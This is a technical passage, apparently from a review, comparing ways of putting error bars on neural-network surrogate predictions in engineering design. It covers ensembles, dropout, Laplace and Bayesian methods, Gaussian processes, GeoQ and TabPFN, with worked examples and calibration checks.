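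A model with one weight shows how the calculation works. Suppose a spoiler at angle x adds w·x counts of drag, and the engineer has results for 1, 2 and 3 degrees with a noise of 1 count. The curvature is H = 1² + 2² + 3² = 14 and the gradient is g = x, so σ(x) = x/√14. The error bar is 0.5 counts at 2 degrees and 5.3 counts at 20 degrees. It grows away from the data, as it should, but the calculation assumes that drag rises in a straight line.

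In *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (1995), Williams, Qazaz and colleagues proved that in models that are linear in their weights, each data point lowers the error bar around it. Where data are plentiful, the variance from the weights is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the data. They found the same pattern in a network with seven weights. One weakness they found is that a single isolated point lowers the error bar almost to the noise level, so if the engineer estimated the noise from a crowded region elsewhere, the model becomes confident from just one result.

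### Why the formula strains on large networks

H has one row and one column for every weight. For a network with a million weights, H has 10¹² entries, which take up about 4 terabytes at four bytes each, and inverting it directly takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. For the largest of the car networks in *CarBench*, with 33 million weights, H would take up more than 4 petabytes. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) calls this storage unfeasible for current networks, even with the usual simplified form of H.

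The other difficulty is that the curvature is close to zero in most directions, and a larger computer would not change that. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) reported that the curvatures of trained networks cluster around zero, apart from a few large ones. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) found only about 900 directions of high curvature in a network with 410,880 weights trained to classify small photographs.

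Kühn and Rosenow trace most of the flat directions to symmetries. In a network with two weights in a row, μ(x) = w₁w₂x, doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves every prediction unchanged, and therefore the loss too. A network with many units per layer has a huge number of such changes that leave the output exactly or nearly the same.

If the curvature is exactly zero in some direction, H has no inverse. Some curvatures also come out slightly negative, because training stops before it reaches a true minimum, and a negative curvature would imply a negative variance. The usual remedy is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation whose curvatures are never negative, and add a prior, an assumption about how large the weights are likely to be. The prior then sets the variance of the weights in flat directions. This matters most for simulations, which have almost no noise. Their data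 determine the weights almost exactly in steep directions, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty lies in flat directions, where its size depends on the engineer's assumption.

The approximation behind the formula also fails for large steps along flat directions. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, the flat direction raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. Tiny steps keep the product close to 1, but a step of 3 gives 4 × (−2) = −8. A program that draws random weights from this distribution and runs the full network will therefore make nonsensical predictions for some draws. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) lists severe underfitting as a known fault of the method. The usual correction replaces the network with its straight-line approximation in the weights, which gᵀH⁻¹g already assumes.

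Many programs save memory by keeping only the steepest directions. According to *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026), the common shortcuts give the discarded directions a variance of exactly zero, which makes the error bars too small. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, measured the effect on a function of one input, keeping at most 50 of 2,701 directions. With the straight-line version, intervals meant to contain 95% of the held-back points contained about 75% after training on 100 points and about 40% after training on 1,000. The intervals contained fewer points after training on more data because the variance in the kept directions shrank while the variance in the discarded ones stayed at zero.

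The same fault appeared when a network of about a million weights was fitted to a real engineering dataset, the compressive strengths of 1,030 concrete mixtures. With 50 directions, the standard formula's 90% intervals contained only about 60% of the held-out strengths.

Edeling and Coveney's own version uses the average loss over the data instead of the sum, and its intervals reached 90% coverage with three directions. They added directions until the intervals covered the held-back mixtures, so the 90% is not an independent test of the method. Using the average also means that the variance in a kept direction no longer falls as data accumulate, although model uncertainty should.

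### Smooth extrapolation and collapsed features

A network's prediction doesn't show whether the input lies outside the range of its training data. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model trained on a sine curve between −π and π, whose predictions are wrong outside that range. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive signals and block negative ones, and far from the data their predictions follow a straight line. If that line continues from π with the sine's slope at that point, the network predicts −3.14 at 2π, where the true value is 0. The predicted curve has no break where the data end, so an engineer who sees only the prediction has no reason to doubt it.

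Jordahn and colleagues point out that a classifier has some protection against overconfidence that a regression network lacks. A yes-or-no classifier has one smooth output, whose sign gives the answer and whose size gives the confidence. The output has to cross zero to change the answer, so the classifier must be unsure somewhere between the two classes. In a regression network with separate outputs for μ and σ, a smooth μ doesn't limit how small σ can be.

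The other obstacle is feature collapse, in which an unusual car gets the same internal features as familiar ones. Squared-error training makes this likely because keeping differences that don't help predict the output doesn't lower the loss. If mirror shape varied in the training cars but made no difference to drag, the network's later layers may lose that information. A car with mirrors large enough to affect drag would then have the same features as an ordinary one.

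Jordahn and colleagues construct a small dataset in which one input sets the average result and another sets the spread. A network trained only to predict the average can discard the second input, and a variance output built on the network's final features cannot recover it. They hypothesise that this is why such outputs do badly on large networks.

Applying the curvature formula to the last layer alone is the least computationally demanding way to make it usable. With 500 final features, H has 250,000 entries instead of 10¹². But the error bar then depends entirely on those features, so if feature collapse gives two cars the same features, they also get the same σ(x).

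### What a Gaussian process costs instead

A Gaussian process has none of these problems with weights, but it requires factorising or inverting a table of correlations between all pairs of training cases. The computing time for that step grows with the cube of the number of cases, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. Memory grows with the square.

This limit is now less strict when the model predicts a single number per design. A table for the drag of 12,000 cars has 144 million entries and takes up about one gigabyte, which an ordinary workstation can handle. The calculation becomes demanding when it is repeated, because a search refits the model after every evaluation and tries many kernel settings each time. Koratikere and Leifsson (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network-based Blackbox Optimization*, add that large tables can become ill-conditioned. Two nearly identical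 designs produce two nearly identical rows, and the inversion magnifies rounding errors until the error bars are unreliable.

Having many design variables causes a different problem. A common kernel sets the correlation to ρ = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two designs and ℓ is the length scale. Suppose a new design differs from the nearest simulated one by half a length scale in every variable.

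| Design variables | Correlation ρ | σ(x) as a share of s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.54 | 84% |
| 20 | 0.08 | 99.7% |

With 20 variables, as in the *DrivAerStar* cars, the nearest simulation hardly narrows the error bar. Nearly the whole space has the same large σ(x), and Koratikere and Leifsson describe the result as over-exploration. A longer length scale would raise the correlations but could make the model overconfident. They also note that the standard kernel assumes f varies in the same way everywhere, an assumption that often fails in many dimensions.

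The formula does not guarantee good error bars even in easier cases. On Lowe and Zapart's sine curve, the Gaussian process gave unrealistically narrow error bars in the noisy region.

### Why engineers still want networks

The computation for one training pass through a network grows only in proportion to the amount of data, and the computation for a prediction doesn't depend on how many cases the network trained on. Lowe and Zapart needed predictions that took little computation in 1998, because their engine controller had 256 kilobytes of memory and tens of milliseconds per decision. They judged that a Gaussian process was probably impractical for it.

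The strongest reason today is that engineers often need a whole field, such as the pressure at every point of a car's surface, to see where the drag comes from. If a Gaussian process treats each surface point as a training case, one car with four million triangles needs a table of 1.6 × 10¹³ entries. That is 16 times the size of H for a network with a million weights, and each added car makes the table larger. A network needs no such table, and it can train on a sample of points from each car, a batch at a time. To put error bars on the pressures it predicts, engineers have to use other means, such as training several networks and measuring how far their predictions differ.

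## Ways of making a network estimate its own error

The most direct way to put an error bar on a network's prediction is to train several networks on the same data and measure how far their predictions differ. Nemani and colleagues credit two studies with prompting much of the later work on error bars for networks. One proposed such ensembles, and the other proposed dropout, which gets a similar spread from a single trained network. Engineers can also treat the weights as uncertain, train another model to predict the network's errors, or use a network that a supplier has pre-trained to return a whole distribution. The source of the spread differs between these methods, which determines how much computation they need and which errors they miss.

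### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of S networks with the same architecture, each trained from its own random starting weights. For a new car, the engineer runs all of them, takes the average prediction as μ(x) and uses the standard deviation of the predictions as σ(x). The networks differ because many weight settings fit the training cars, and different starts lead to different settings. Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, used five networks and trained each on a different random 80% of the results, which adds to the spread.

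Each network can also return its own variance through a second output, as in Nix and Weigend's method. The two sources then add up:

σ²(x) = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predictions.

Suppose five networks predict a car's drag as 278, 279, 280, 281 and 282 counts, and each also returns a standard deviation of 3 counts. The average of their variances is 9 and the variance of their predictions is 2.5. Adding these gives 11.5, so the combined standard deviation σ(x) is √11.5, or about 3.4 counts. The spread of the predictions estimates model uncertainty, and the standard deviations the networks return estimate the noise or residual error.

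An ensemble of S networks takes S times as much computing as one network, both to train and to use. Nguyen, Serino and colleagues (2026) report in *GeoQ* that, for predicting how two gases mix after a shock wave, one network with dropout took 1.1 hours to train and an ensemble of ten took 11 hours. Prediction time is rarely a problem, since five predictions at 30 milliseconds each take almost no time compared with a simulation. Training time matters more, especially in a search that retrains the networks after every evaluation.

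An ensemble can also be too confident when it has very little data. In plots by Li and colleagues, cutting the number of training points sometimes made the networks agree more. To find out why, the researchers trained pairs of networks on a test problem with five inputs and computed the loss along the straight line between each pair's weights. With few points, the loss stayed fairly flat along the line, so the two networks had probably settled in the same broad valley of low loss. With more data, the valleys became more distinct and the weights of separately trained networks less alike.

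This matters for searches because they work with few results. Li and colleagues note that standard tests of Bayesian optimisation rarely go beyond about 600 results, while researchers often train deep ensembles on datasets such as 50,000 labelled photographs. An ensemble's error bars may therefore be least reliable early in a search, when the laboratory most needs them to guide exploration.

### The error in σ itself

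A standard deviation estimated from a handful of predictions is only approximate. Hirt, Suwanto and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Surrogate Modeling for Closed-Loop Learning*, give the usual estimate from S sampled networks:

σ²(x) ≈ (1/(S − 1)) Σ (μₛ(x) − μ(x))²,

where μₛ(x) is the prediction of network s. If the predictions follow a normal distribution with variance v, the sum divided by v follows a chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. Its mean is S − 1 and its variance is 2(S − 1), so the estimated variance has a relative error of √(2/(S − 1)). Taking the square root halves a small relative error, so the relative error of σ is about

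1/√(2(S − 1)).

This is 35% for five networks and 16% for 20 samples. Getting it down to 10% takes 51 networks.

An error of this size can change which experiment a laboratory runs. In the earlier adhesive example, expected improvement switched from the unfamiliar recipe B to the safe recipe A once the surrogate understated B's σ by about 10%. Suppose the predicted strength is exactly right and an infinitely large ensemble would give exactly the right σ for B. An ensemble of five drawn from it would still understate σ by 10% or more about 49% of the time, and 20 samples would do so about 31% of the time.

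These errors don't average out over a region either. The same five networks score every candidate, so if their predictions happen to agree for one shape, they will also agree for similar shapes. Multiplying all the error bars by one factor doesn't correct this, because the error varies from region to region.

### Dropout left on at prediction time

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units, often 10%, at each training step and scales up the remaining signals to compensate. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but to get error bars they leave it on, run the same design through the network perhaps 20 times, and take the mean and standard deviation of the results. Taylor, Mueller and Bessac (2026), in *Multi-modal Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates with Conjugate Last-Layer Estimation*, describe this as an approximate Bayesian method in which each weight is either zero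 or a fixed value.

Unlike an ensemble, dropout needs only one training run. Nguyen and colleagues trained a dropout network on a chaotic fluid equation in 9 minutes and an ensemble in 45. Prediction took 5 minutes with either, because dropout still needs a separate forecast for every sample.

The spread comes from the random switching, and its size depends on the dropout rate. Consider dropout applied just before a network's last layer, which adds up contributions c₁, c₂ and so on from its features. With dropout rate p, the variance of the sum is

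(p/(1 − p)) Σ cₖ².

If 100 features contribute 1 count each and p is 10%, the standard deviation is 3.3 counts. If ten features contribute 10 counts each, the prediction is the same but the standard deviation is 10.5 counts. The formula does not include the number of training cars, so more data can narrow this error bar only by changing the contributions. Model uncertainty should fall with more data even if the contributions stay the same. An engineer who leaves dropout on therefore has to check the size of the error bars against held-back data.

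### Sampling the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single trained setting. Hirt and colleagues describe the usual construction. Before seeing any data, the engineer assumes that each weight follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ν, the prior variance. The engineer also assumes that results scatter around the network's output with a noise variance σₙ². Given the data, the probability of a weight setting w is proportional to e^(−U(w)), where

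U(w) = Σ (yᵢ − μ_w(xᵢ))²/(2σₙ²) + Σ wⱼ²/(2ν).

The first sum is large when the network fits the data poorly, and the second is large when the weights are large. No formula gives the resulting distribution of predictions, so a program has to draw samples from it.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws them by treating U as a landscape and the weights as the position of a ball rolling over it:

1. Give the ball a random push.
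2. Follow its motion for a number of small steps, using the slope of U at each one.
3. Accept the new position, or return to the old one with a probability that depends on how much numerical error the small steps have introduced.
4. Record the weights and start again.

The ball spends most of its time where U is low, so the recorded weight settings are samples from the right distribution. The engineer then treats the networks with these weights like the members of an ensemble.

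Each small step requires computing the slope of U over the whole dataset. According to Li and colleagues, this limits the method in practice to networks with a few hundred thousand weights, while the smallest car network in *CarBench* has 1.4 million. Taylor and colleagues point out that successive samples resemble each other, so a thousand recorded settings carry less information than a thousand independent ones. A variant that computes the slope from small random batches of data is much faster, but Li and colleagues warn that its error bars can be inaccurate.

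Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is fast enough for small surrogates. One complete search on a function of two variables took Li and colleagues 214 seconds with this method, 190 with an ensemble and 2.6 with a Gaussian process, and an engineer whose evaluations take hours would not notice the difference. Li and colleagues call Hamiltonian Monte Carlo the "gold standard" because its samples converge on the exact posterior distribution, but that distribution is only as good as the prior, noise variance and network design the engineer chose.

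### How the settings change the error bars

Li and colleagues showed how much a Bayesian network's settings affect its error bars by fitting networks to the same four data points. Their basic network had three hidden layers of 128 units, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1. They changed one setting at a time and plotted the error bars from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

| Setting | Effect on the error bars |
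|---|---|
| Prior variance (0.1, 1 or 10) | At high values they are wide between the points, and the curve fits the points well. At very low values they collapse. |
| Noise variance (0.1, 1 or 10) | At high values the curve fits the points poorly, and the error bars hardly narrow near them. |
| Number of hidden layers | More layers make them much wider. |
| Units per layer | Wider layers make them wider. Narrow layers give much flatter curves. |

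The activation function, the formula each unit applies to its signal, also matters. Units that block negative signals gave jagged curves, while units with a smooth S-shaped response gave curves like those of a Gaussian process.

A short calculation suggests why depth and width act like a larger prior variance. Suppose a layer has H units that block negative signals, and its incoming weights are drawn with variance ν. Before the network has seen any data, the layer multiplies the variance of the signal by about Hν/2. With 128 units and ν = 1, the factor is 64, so each extra layer makes the spread of possible outputs about eight times as large. With ν = 0.1, each layer makes it only about 2.5 times as large. The data restrict the curves close to the four points, but much less between and beyond them. Taylor and colleagues avoid the dependence on width by dividing each layer's signals by the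 square root of the number of units.

Four data points aren't enough to determine which of these error bars is right. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues chose between nine combinations of prior and noise variance after each round of evaluations, by training on 80% of the results and keeping the combination that best predicted the other 20%. Many of their searches started with ten results, so the first choice depended on how well each combination predicted two results.

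They also ran a much longer search over 200 network designs for each of three problems. The best network for one problem had a single hidden layer and a noise variance of 0.26. The best for another had five layers and a noise variance of 26.3. They had scaled the results to have a variance of 1, so this assumed noise far exceeded the variation in the data. They chose that setting for how well it found good designs, and it did not noticeably beat the original one, so it is little evidence of which error bars are accurate. A Gaussian process also depends on its settings, but it has only a few, and their effects are easier to predict.

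### When every network makes the same mistake

Ensembles, dropout and Monte Carlo sampling all use disagreement as the error bar. Write the prediction of network s as

μₛ(x) = f(x) + b(x) + eₛ(x),

where f(x) is the true value, b(x) is the error that all the networks share, and eₛ(x) is the part that differs between them. The standard deviation across networks measures only eₛ(x). Adding more networks makes the estimate of that part more precise, but b(x) remains in the average and never appears in σ(x).

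Suppose an engineer trains five networks only on fastbacks, and they predict that an estate's drag is between 278 and 282 counts, with a standard deviation of 1.6 counts. If the true drag is 299 counts, their average prediction is off by 19 counts, or 12 standard deviations. The networks' disagreement is a reliable estimate of their error only if the true value is distributed like another network's prediction. That isn't the case here, because none of the networks was trained on estates.

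The networks tend to make the same errors for several reasons. They train on the same cars, so the same kinds of car are missing from their training data. They receive the same description of each design, so if the engineer leaves out ground clearance, none of them can account for it. They usually have the same architecture, so they tend to extrapolate in similar ways. Giving each network different training data or a different architecture reduces some of this overlap, but it can't supply information missing from the whole dataset.

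Nguyen and colleagues tested the error estimates of an ensemble and of dropout on a function of one variable. They trained the networks on 1,200 points from the middle half of the range and tested them across the whole range, so half the test points lay outside the training range. The 95% intervals contained 49% of the true values for the ensemble and 15% for dropout. In both cases the estimated error σ(x) grew where the actual errors grew, with a correlation of about 0.98, but it was far too small. Recalibrating on held-back points from the middle half probably wouldn't fix this, because the error bars need a much larger correction outside the middle half than inside it.

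A Gaussian process did far better, with intervals that contained all the true values. It also predicted the function much more accurately, so the result reflects how well a Gaussian process suits a smooth one-variable function as much as it reflects the quality of the error bars.

### The Laplace approximation and Bayesian last layers

The curvature method from the previous section is usually called the Laplace approximation. It needs only one trained network. Its straight-line version amounts to a Gaussian process whose kernel treats two cars as similar if the same small changes in the weights would change both predictions in the same way. On Li and colleagues' two-variable function, a whole search with this method took 19 seconds, about a tenth of the time for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The method still has difficulty with flat directions and large networks.

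A Bayesian last layer avoids most of the computing by treating only the final weights as uncertain. The engineer trains the network normally, fixes everything up to the last layer, and lists the features φ(x) that this layer receives. The rest is ordinary Bayesian linear regression:

σ²(x) = φ(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ φ(x), with A = ΦᵀΦ/σₙ² + I/ν.

The matrix Φ holds the features of all the training cars, one car per row, and I is the identity matrix. With a few hundred features, the calculation takes a fraction of a second.

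An example with two features shows how the error bar responds to an unfamiliar car. Suppose 100 training cars all have the value 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, the noise is 1 count, and the prior standard deviation of each weight is 10 counts. A new car with the same features gets σ = 0.1 counts. A car with the value 1 for feature 2 gets σ = 10 counts, because the training data don't constrain that feature's weight. An unusual car therefore gets a large error bar only if it activates features that the training cars did not. If the network gives it the same features as an ordinary car, σ stays at 0.1 counts.

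Taylor and colleagues say that a Bayesian last layer generally shows less spread than a fully Bayesian network, since it ignores uncertainty in all the earlier weights. Their method uses variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions for the weights and finds the member closest to the true distribution. The usual family treats every weight as independent, and they warn that this can be a poor approximation because the weights depend strongly on each other. In the network μ(x) = w₁w₂x from the previous section, raising w₁ doesn't change the prediction if w₂ falls enough to keep their product the same. A distribution that treats the two as independent has to exclude most of those combinations, which usually makes the error bars too narrow.

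### A Gaussian process on the network's features

Deep kernel learning also works with features, but it replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process. The network g converts a design into features, and the Gaussian process uses the distance between features instead of the distance between designs:

k(x, x′) = k_base(g(x), g(x′)).

Fitting the model usually adjusts the network's weights and the kernel settings together to make the observed results as probable as possible. The standard Gaussian-process formula then gives μ(x) and σ(x). The network can learn that one variable barely matters or that the function changes faster in one region. An ordinary kernel on the raw inputs handles both cases badly.

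The spread comes only from the Gaussian process, while the network's weights have single fixed values. With little data, a flexible network can find features that fit the results well, but σ(x) doesn't reflect other features that would have fitted equally well. Feature collapse affects this method too, since σ(x) depends on distances between features. Nemani and colleagues' tutorial covers one remedy, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, which limits each layer's weights so that designs far apart in the inputs stay apart in the features.

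Deep kernel learning requires both training a network and fitting a Gaussian process, so it takes more computation than either alone. On the two-variable function, Li and colleagues' search took 125 seconds with it and 2.6 seconds with an ordinary Gaussian process.

### Infinitely wide networks

Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that a Bayesian network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the layer grows infinitely wide. Later work extended the result to deep networks. An engineer can therefore use the predictions of an infinitely wide Bayesian network without building or sampling any network.

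Hirt and colleagues give the kernel, which a program computes layer by layer. For designs x and x′ with d variables, the input layer has the covariance

K⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x · x′)/d,

where σ_w² and σ_b² are the prior variances of the weights and of the biases, the constants that each unit adds. Each further layer takes the covariance of the layer before, works out the average product of two units' outputs, multiplies it by σ_w² and adds σ_b². For common activation functions this average has an exact formula. The final covariance goes into the usual Gaussian-process equations. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the whole search took 4 seconds.

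The wide network's kernel treats designs with many variables quite differently from an ordinary kernel. For example, one design might have every variable at 0.5, and a neighbour might have variables that alternate between 0.3 and 0.7. With an ordinary kernel and a length scale of 0.4, each variable differs by half a length scale, and the correlation between the two designs falls to 0.08 with 20 variables. With σ_w² = 10 and σ_b² = 1.6, the settings that Li and colleagues used, the wide network's input layer gives a correlation of 0.95. This value is the same for 2, 20 or 200 variables because the formula divides by the number of variables, d, and it is still about 0.96 after three hidden layers. Once the first design has been evaluated, σ(x) at the neighbour is therefore about 28% of its prior value with the wide network's kernel, compared with 99.7% with the ordinary one.

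Such high correlations help only if the function varies that smoothly. Li and colleagues checked this by computing the probability of 1,000 sampled values of a standard test function under each kernel. The ordinary kernel fitted better with 10 or 20 variables, and the wide network with 50 or 100. Hirt and colleagues chose the wide network as a candidate for tuning controllers with more than a thousand settings.

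The infinitely wide network can't learn features from data, because its kernel is fixed. Its error bars also depend on an arbitrary choice of origin. At the input layer, the prior variance is 1.6 for a design whose variables are all 0 and 11.6 for one whose variables are all 1. So, for no physical reason, the error bars are wider at one corner of the design space than at the opposite one before any design has been evaluated.

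### A second model for the errors

A model can also learn the errors directly. Leifsson, Nagawkar and colleagues (2022), in *Global Surrogate Modeling by Neural Network-Based Model Uncertainty*, used two networks. The first predicts the result, and the second predicts the squared error of the first. The program repeats these steps:

1. Train the first network on one set of evaluated designs.
2. Compute its squared errors on a separate set, which it has never trained on.
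3. Train the second network on those errors.
4. Run the true evaluation where the second network predicts the largest error, and add the result to the first set.

The second network needs a separate set of points because the first network's errors on its own training points would be too small to learn from. This set requires extra evaluations. On a test function of two variables, the first network ended up with 60 points and the second needed another 100. On a function of one variable, the numbers were 13 and 10. The first network became accurate on both functions, but Leifsson and colleagues did not compare their method with any other. They describe their program as a way to build an accurate surrogate over the whole space, so it tests where the error is largest even if the results there are poor.

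The second network is an ordinary network trained with squared error, and far from its training data its output is as unreliable as the first network's. If none of the 160 points is near a sharp peak, both networks will miss the peak, and the predicted error there will be small.

GeoQ, published by Los Alamos National Laboratory in August 2026, tries to predict how errors grow as designs move away from the data. It rests on a simple bound. Suppose the true drag changes by at most 2 counts per degree of roof angle and the surrogate's prediction by at most 3. The surrogate's error can then change by at most 5 counts per degree. If it missed one car by 4 counts, its error on a car 2 degrees away is at most 14 counts. Nobody knows these maximum rates in practice, and the worst case is usually far too pessimistic, so GeoQ learns the growth from examples:

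1. Divide the training designs into groups, usually clusters of similar designs.
2. For each group, train a temporary copy of the surrogate on all the other groups and record its errors on the group left out.
3. For each left-out design, find the nearest design in that copy's training data, called the anchor, and record how much larger the error is than at the anchor.
4. Train a model to predict the 95th percentile of this excess from the displacement between the design and its anchor, and from the average distance to the nearest 20 designs.
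5. For a new design, add the predicted excess to the final surrogate's known error at the anchor.

The training loss penalises an error bar that is too small 19 times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount, so that the learned error bar estimates a 95th percentile. GeoQ also returns a support score, which measures how closely the new design's position relative to the data resembles the positions in the examples. If the score is worse than those of 95% of the examples, GeoQ flags the error bar as unsupported.

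The main drawback is one extra training run per group. On the gas-mixing problem with ten groups, this took 12.5 hours, slightly longer than the ensemble of ten. Prediction is faster than with the ensemble because the engineer runs only the surrogate and the error model. For weather forecasts, it took 1.2 seconds instead of 20.

Leaving out clusters trains the error model on unfamiliar designs, which the disagreement-based methods don't do. In the one-variable test that went beyond the training range, GeoQ's error bars contained 80% of the errors, compared with 49% for the ensemble. GeoQ counted 58% of the test points as supported, and its error bars contained all the errors at those points. GeoQ measures the distance to the nearest designs in the inputs, where a strange car with ordinary features is still far from the other cars. This can also partly compensate for feature collapse.

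A good support score does not guarantee accurate error bars. GeoQ counted every weather-forecast test case as supported, but its error bars contained only 90% of the errors instead of the intended 95%. Coverage also depends on the number of groups. On the chaotic fluid equation, it was 55% with two groups, 87% with five and 81% with twenty. With two groups the temporary copies have too little training data, and with twenty the left-out designs lie too close to the rest to show how large the errors are far from the training data.

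### Networks pre-trained to return a distribution

All the methods above fit at least one model to the engineer's data. A prior-data fitted network has already learned how to make predictions with error bars from small datasets, so it needs no training on the new problem. *α-PFN* (2026) describes how this works:

1. The supplier writes a program that generates synthetic datasets, for example by drawing random functions and evaluating them at random inputs.
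2. For each dataset, the training program shows the network some of the results and hides the others.
3. The network returns a probability distribution for each hidden result, and training rewards it for giving the true value a high probability.
4. In use, the engineer enters the results so far along with the new inputs, and the network returns a distribution for each input in a single pass.

The network gets the best possible score by returning the correct distribution of the hidden results given the visible ones. With enough training, it therefore approximates the Bayesian answer for the kinds of problem that the program generates. In 2023, *PFNs4BO* used such networks as direct replacements for Gaussian processes, with synthetic data drawn from Gaussian processes, Bayesian neural networks and a model that imitates an established optimiser.

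The best-known family is TabPFN, which works on tables with one row per case and one column per variable. The original version took up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), released in September, has 220 million weights and handles a million rows and up to 6,000 columns. It was still the newest base model in Prior Labs' *Changelog* (2026) in November. An engineer could use TabPFN-3.5 to predict drag from a table of 12,000 cars described by 20 shape parameters, which is well within its limits. It isn't designed to predict the pressure at millions of points on a car's surface.

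The supplier has already trained the model, so the engineer's computing time goes mostly to prediction. TabPFN-3.5 runs its network eight times per prediction by default, and beyond about 128,000 rows the computing time grows with the square of the number of rows. The model can process the training rows once and store the result, and predictions then take well under a second. In a search, the rows change after every evaluation, so the program has to process them again, but this takes little time for a few hundred rows.

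*GIT-BO* (2025) uses TabPFN v2 for Bayesian optimisation. At each step, the program generates thousands of candidates and gives them to the model together with the results so far. The model returns a mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x) for every candidate in one pass, and the program uses an upper confidence bound to choose which to evaluate next. This version of TabPFN accepts at most 10,000 rows, including both results and candidates. The program also uses the gradients of the model's predictions to find the few directions in the design space that matter most, and it was tested on problems with up to 500 variables. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) found TabPFN promising for small and medium-sized problems but not a universal replacement for other surrogates.

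These error bars have a similar weakness to those based on disagreement, because they are right only for problems like the synthetic ones. If the generator rarely produces functions with sudden jumps, the network will return narrow distributions near a jump. Vu, Lähdesmäki and Martinelli (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Latent Space Bayesian Optimization*, describe such a mismatch for molecules. Their search works on a compressed code for each molecule, and the relation between the code and the molecule's score looks very different from the problems in the pre-training data. They trained the model further on synthetic molecule problems, with a penalty for moving too far from the original weights, and report strong results on held-out molecule tasks.

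Unfamiliar inputs within a single problem are a separate difficulty. Prior Labs' *Add v3 OOD checkpoints + README rows* offers versions of TabPFN-3 for data outside the training range. They have the same weights as the standard model and differ only in how they rescale the inputs. Prior Labs also reports tests of TabPFN-3.5 in which a whole group, such as a hospital or a country, is missing from the training data, as estates were in the car example. Conventional networks tuned for each dataset predicted best across all dataset sizes combined, but TabPFN-3.5 matched them on datasets of up to 100,000 rows. These tests measure only how accurate the predictions are, so an engineer would still need to check the error bars on a group left out of their own data.

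### Comparing the methods

The table gives training compute relative to one ordinary network, and S is the number of networks or samples. The recalibration column applies when the engineer has held back some results from the same kind of design. Nguyen and colleagues rate Gaussian processes and their own method as strong at flagging unfamiliar inputs, ensembles as moderate and Bayesian networks as weak to moderate.

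| Method | Cost of training | Cost of one prediction | Response to unfamiliar inputs | Need for recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | S times | S passes | σ usually grows, but often too little; misses shared errors | Yes |
| Dropout | About the same | S passes | σ may grow, but often far too little | Yes, since the dropout rate sets the size of σ |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Very high; practical only for small networks | S passes | Depends on prior variance, depth and width | Yes, unless the settings are known to suit the problem |
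| Laplace approximation | Same, plus a large matrix | One pass plus slopes for each weight | Depends on the prior and on a straight-line approximation | Yes |
| Bayesian last layer | Same, plus a small matrix | One pass | σ grows only if the features differ | Yes; σ is often too small |
| Gaussian process on features | Same or higher, plus the cube of the number of cases | One pass plus the kernel | σ grows with distance between features; feature collapse hides some inputs | Yes |
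| Infinitely wide network | No network; the cube of the number of cases | Kernel formula | σ grows away from the data, in a way the fixed kernel determines | Often |
| Two networks | Twice, plus extra true evaluations | Two passes | Unreliable away from the error data | Yes |
| GeoQ | One extra training run per group | One pass plus the error model | σ grows as it did for left-out groups; flags unsupported inputs | Partly built in, but worth checking |
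| TabPFN | None for the engineer | One or several passes over all the data | Depends on the synthetic training data | Less often, but worth checking |

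## What makes an error estimate reliable

Every method above returns a σ(x), which an engineer can check only by comparing it with the surrogate's errors on designs held back from training. One score is not enough, because a σ(x) can have the right size on average and still not help the engineer decide about a particular car. The engineer needs to check separately whether the error bars are the right size (calibration), how narrow they are (sharpness), whether they are larger where the errors are larger (ranking), and whether they grow for unfamiliar designs.

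### Calibration

Let eᵢ = yᵢ − μ(xᵢ) be the error on held-back case i. Coverage is the share of the N cases whose error falls inside the stated interval. For 95% intervals and normal errors,

coverage = (number of cases with |eᵢ| ≤ 1.96 σ(xᵢ)) / N,

which should be about 0.95. The other common measure divides each error by its σ and takes the root mean square,

z-RMS = √[(1/N) Σ (eᵢ/σ(xᵢ))²],

which should be about 1. Suppose a surrogate misses three cars by 2, 6 and 9 counts, and its σ values for them are 2, 3 and 3. The ratios are 1, 2 and 3, so the z-RMS is 2.2, and the 95% intervals contain only one of the three true values. These error bars are less than half the size they should be.

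Both measures are averages, so a model can pass them even if its error bars don't show which cars it predicts badly. Surrogate B in the opening section missed nine cars by 3 counts and the tenth by 53, which gives a root mean square error of exactly 17 counts. If the engineer gives every car σ = 17, the z-RMS is 1, and the 90% intervals, which reach 28 counts either side of the prediction, contain nine of the ten true values. Both results are perfect, yet the error bar is almost six times the actual error for nine of the cars and less than a third of it for the tenth. With the earlier drag limit of 0.280, any car with a predicted drag of 0.275 has an estimated 38% chance of exceeding the limit, so the engineer can't tell which car to simulate.

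Calibration doesn't require accurate predictions either. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) points out that a model that predicts zero for every input can be perfectly calibrated under one common definition. For cars, the equivalent is predicting the average drag for every design and using the spread of drag across all cars as σ.

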